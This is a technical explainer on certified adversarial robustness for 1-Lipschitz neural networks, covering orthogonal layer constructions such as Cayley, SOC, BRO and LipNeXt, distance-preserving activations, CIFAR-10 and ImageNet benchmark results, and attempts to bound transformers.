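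Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a given radius. Gradient masking can't inflate it because the proof doesn't involve an attack. Overconfidence can't inflate it either, because scaling up the logits also scales up the Lipschitz constant.

The certificate is useless for most networks that lack such a constraint. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary ResNet-56 whose lead on one CIFAR-10 image is 10.2 but disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a proven radius of 0.24 on the same image. Adversarial training doesn't solve the problem, as adversarially trained networks apparently had a certified accuracy of 0% in a CIFAR-10 comparison in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021).

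### Constructing an orthogonal layer

Repeating the Parseval correction can make a matrix orthogonal to within rounding error. Brau and colleagues point out that with β = ½ the repeated correction is a standard orthogonalization algorithm. A singular value of 0.9 rises to 0.9855 after one correction, to 0.9997 after two, and to within a millionth of 1 after three. Parseval training uses a far smaller β, so it stops well short of exact orthogonality.

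Most newer layers need no correction. They train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute an orthogonal matrix W from it. The optimizer can change θ freely, and W stays orthogonal. The Cayley transform does this in two steps:

A = θ − θᵀ

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The matrix A is skew-symmetric, meaning transposing it reverses its sign. Transposing therefore turns I − A into I + A and vice versa, so the factors in WᵀW cancel and leave the identity. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), W is a rotation by 90 degrees.

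Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because an orthogonal weight matrix doesn't make the whole operation orthogonal. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) solves this with the Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel as a sum of waves. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution multiplies the channels at each frequency by a separate small matrix. Applying the Cayley transform to each of these matrices makes the convolution exactly orthogonal. A 32 × 32 feature map has 1,024 frequencies, each with its own matrix, though symmetry halves the computation.

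*Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021) introduced SOC, which avoids the Fourier transform. It builds a skew-symmetric filter and uses the fact that the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Each power of A requires one more ordinary convolution, so the layer computes only the first few terms, which makes the result approximately orthogonal. For the 2 × 2 matrix A above, stopping at A² stretches distances by 12%, and stopping at A⁵ stretches them by 0.09%. These errors multiply over many layers, so *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) corrects its certificates for them. SOC also has to repeat the convolutions for every image it classifies. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, instead computes the exponential of the filter once, but the resulting filter is larger, which limits the gain in speed.

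Block reflector layers, or BRO, come from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Their formula is

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where V is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows. The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by V's columns, and projecting twice is the same as projecting once. Hence W² = I − 4P + 4P = I, and since W is symmetric, it is orthogonal. W reverses every vector in that space and leaves perpendicular vectors alone. With a single column, it is the Householder reflection.

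BRO handles convolutions through the Fourier transform, as the Cayley layer does, but it inverts a smaller matrix at each frequency. Unlike SOC, it needs no truncated series. However, one BRO layer can represent only reflections, while the Cayley transform and the exponential produce rotations. Stacking BRO layers helps because two reflections can combine into a rotation.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates orthogonal weights directly instead of computing them from an unconstrained matrix. It starts with orthogonal weights and multiplies them at each update by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, which keeps them orthogonal. Because the updates are small, two to four terms of the exponential's power series are usually enough, and an exact correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

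LipNeXt also has no learned convolutions. The paper proves that a convolution on one channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image, reverse its sign, or do both. The network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

### Activations that preserve distances

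ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it often reduces it. For example, it turns both −1 and −4 into 0, which erases the difference between them. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights in later layers, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't, so every loss of distance reduces how far the correct class's score can lead the others.

GroupSort, from *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group. The version with groups of two is called MaxMin, and it turns the pair (−4, −1) into (−1, −4). Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the gradient keeps its length on the backward pass, whereas ReLU sets part of it to zero. Sorting is also nonlinear, because the rearrangement depends on the input.

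LipNeXt uses an even simpler activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. This activation raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only half a point over MaxMin. ReLU may still be usable, since Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

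### Different layers in the same network

Lai and colleagues compared several layers by swapping them into one CIFAR-10 architecture. They trained every version with the same loss and four million extra images from a generative model. The comparison includes LOT, an orthogonal layer that needs an iterative matrix square root, and a soft constraint that penalizes large estimates of each layer's Lipschitz constant.

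| Layer | Number of layers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 85.7% | 76.4% |
| Cayley | 6 | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| SOC | 12 | 86.6% | 78.2% |
| Lipschitz penalty | 12 | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| BRO | 12 | 87.2% | 78.3% |

The choice of layer makes a difference of less than two points, and part of that comes from network depth, because LOT and Cayley needed too much memory to run with 12 layers. The Lipschitz penalty is 0.2 points behind BRO. A certificate evidently doesn't require orthogonal layers, as long as there is a valid bound on the network's Lipschitz constant and training keeps it low. BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, uses the penalty in its first layer, and in six more layers on ImageNet.

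The layers differ more in speed than in certified accuracy. In a ten-layer network on CIFAR-100, LOT took 4.7 times as long to train as BRO. SOC took about 20% less time to train than BRO but was almost eight times slower at classifying images. Certified accuracy was 35.5% with SOC, 36.1% with LOT and 36.7% with BRO.

Training these networks requires no attacks, but it takes many epochs. Lai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs. At two passes per batch, this equals the number of passes in 200 epochs of PGD-3, not counting the work of orthogonalizing the weights. On ImageNet, BRONet took 10.5 minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs, or about 70 hours for its 400 epochs. The main reason to use these layers is therefore the robustness certificate rather than any saving in computation.

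### Results at 36/255

The highest certified accuracies published in 2025 and 2026 appear to be those of LipNeXt. The table compares it with BRONet.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
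| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Much of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size. A version with 64 million parameters reached 71.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 without generated images, only 0.6 points more than BRONet. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter version is just half a point ahead of a BRONet that has less than a twentieth as many parameters and was trained with two million generated images. Hu and colleagues make a good case that their design trains efficiently at this scale, since the one-billion-parameter version took less time per epoch than BRONet.

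A single limit on the whole network also restricts the functions it can learn, which reduces clean accuracy. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that such networks generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalizing from it. Even the largest LipNeXt reaches only 57.0% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, 20 points below the adversarially trained Swin-B.

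### How small the radius is

A certified radius of 36/255 limits the L2 norm of the whole perturbation, while an L-infinity budget of 8/255 limits the change to each value. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 36/255 changes each value by 0.65/255, and on ImageNet by less than 0.1/255. On CIFAR-10, the 8/255 budget allows an L2 norm of up to 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius of 0.14.

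Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. For the LipNeXt without generated images, it drops from 73.2% at a radius of 36/255 to 43.3% at 108/255 (0.42). Lai and colleagues plotted the leads that their networks reached on training images, and none was above 2.0. A lead of 2.46 is needed to cover all L-infinity perturbations of 8/255.

Results under attack are less pessimistic at the larger budget. Under L-infinity AutoAttack, BRONet had 68.8% accuracy at 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255. Single-step adversarial training with lp-FGSM was 7 points more accurate at 2/255 and 21 points more accurate at 8/255. However, lp-FGSM used a separate network for each budget, and BRONet was designed for L2 perturbations and had no training against L-infinity attacks. Networks trained with interval bounds can be certified at 8/255 on about 35% of CIFAR-10 images, with clean accuracy of around 50%, according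 to figures that Lai and colleagues collected.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

*LiST* (2026) explains that certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because the proof may fail for a robust image, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Lai and colleagues measured both for a smaller BRONet on CIFAR-10.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
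|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

At 36/255, the network's true robust accuracy lies between 69.9% and 76.1%. The range widens from 6 points to 22 at the largest radius, so certified accuracy becomes a poor estimate of true robust accuracy as perturbations grow. Comparing one network's certified accuracy with another's accuracy under AutoAttack would unfairly penalize the certified network.

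The lower bound also depends on correct software. Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it too early makes the certified radius too large. They also describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a network as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

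### Transformers with Lipschitz bounds

All the certified results above come from networks without attention, the operation a transformer uses to mix information between the parts of its input, called tokens. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies tokens by one another to decide how much weight each receives. For example, suppose the input is two single-number tokens, 0 and a, and all the learned weights equal 1. The first output is a/2, and its slope with respect to the first token is ½ + a²/4. This slope grows without bound as a increases, from 25.5 at a = 10 to about 2,500 at a = 100.

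*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) enforces a Lipschitz bound on transformers throughout training. The method rescales the attention scores, replaces residual sums with weighted averages, removes layer normalization, and limits the norm of every weight matrix. A language model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required loosening the weight limits until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴.

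A bound that large can't certify anything, but it is probably a poor guide to how the model behaves. The model's largest internal activation on a large batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model seems to operate far from the worst case.

Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness only on small fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, not on a transformer. Two networks with about 45% clean accuracy had Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, measured in a norm that averages over a layer's units. Under L2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, borrows other features of transformer design but replaces attention with shifts.
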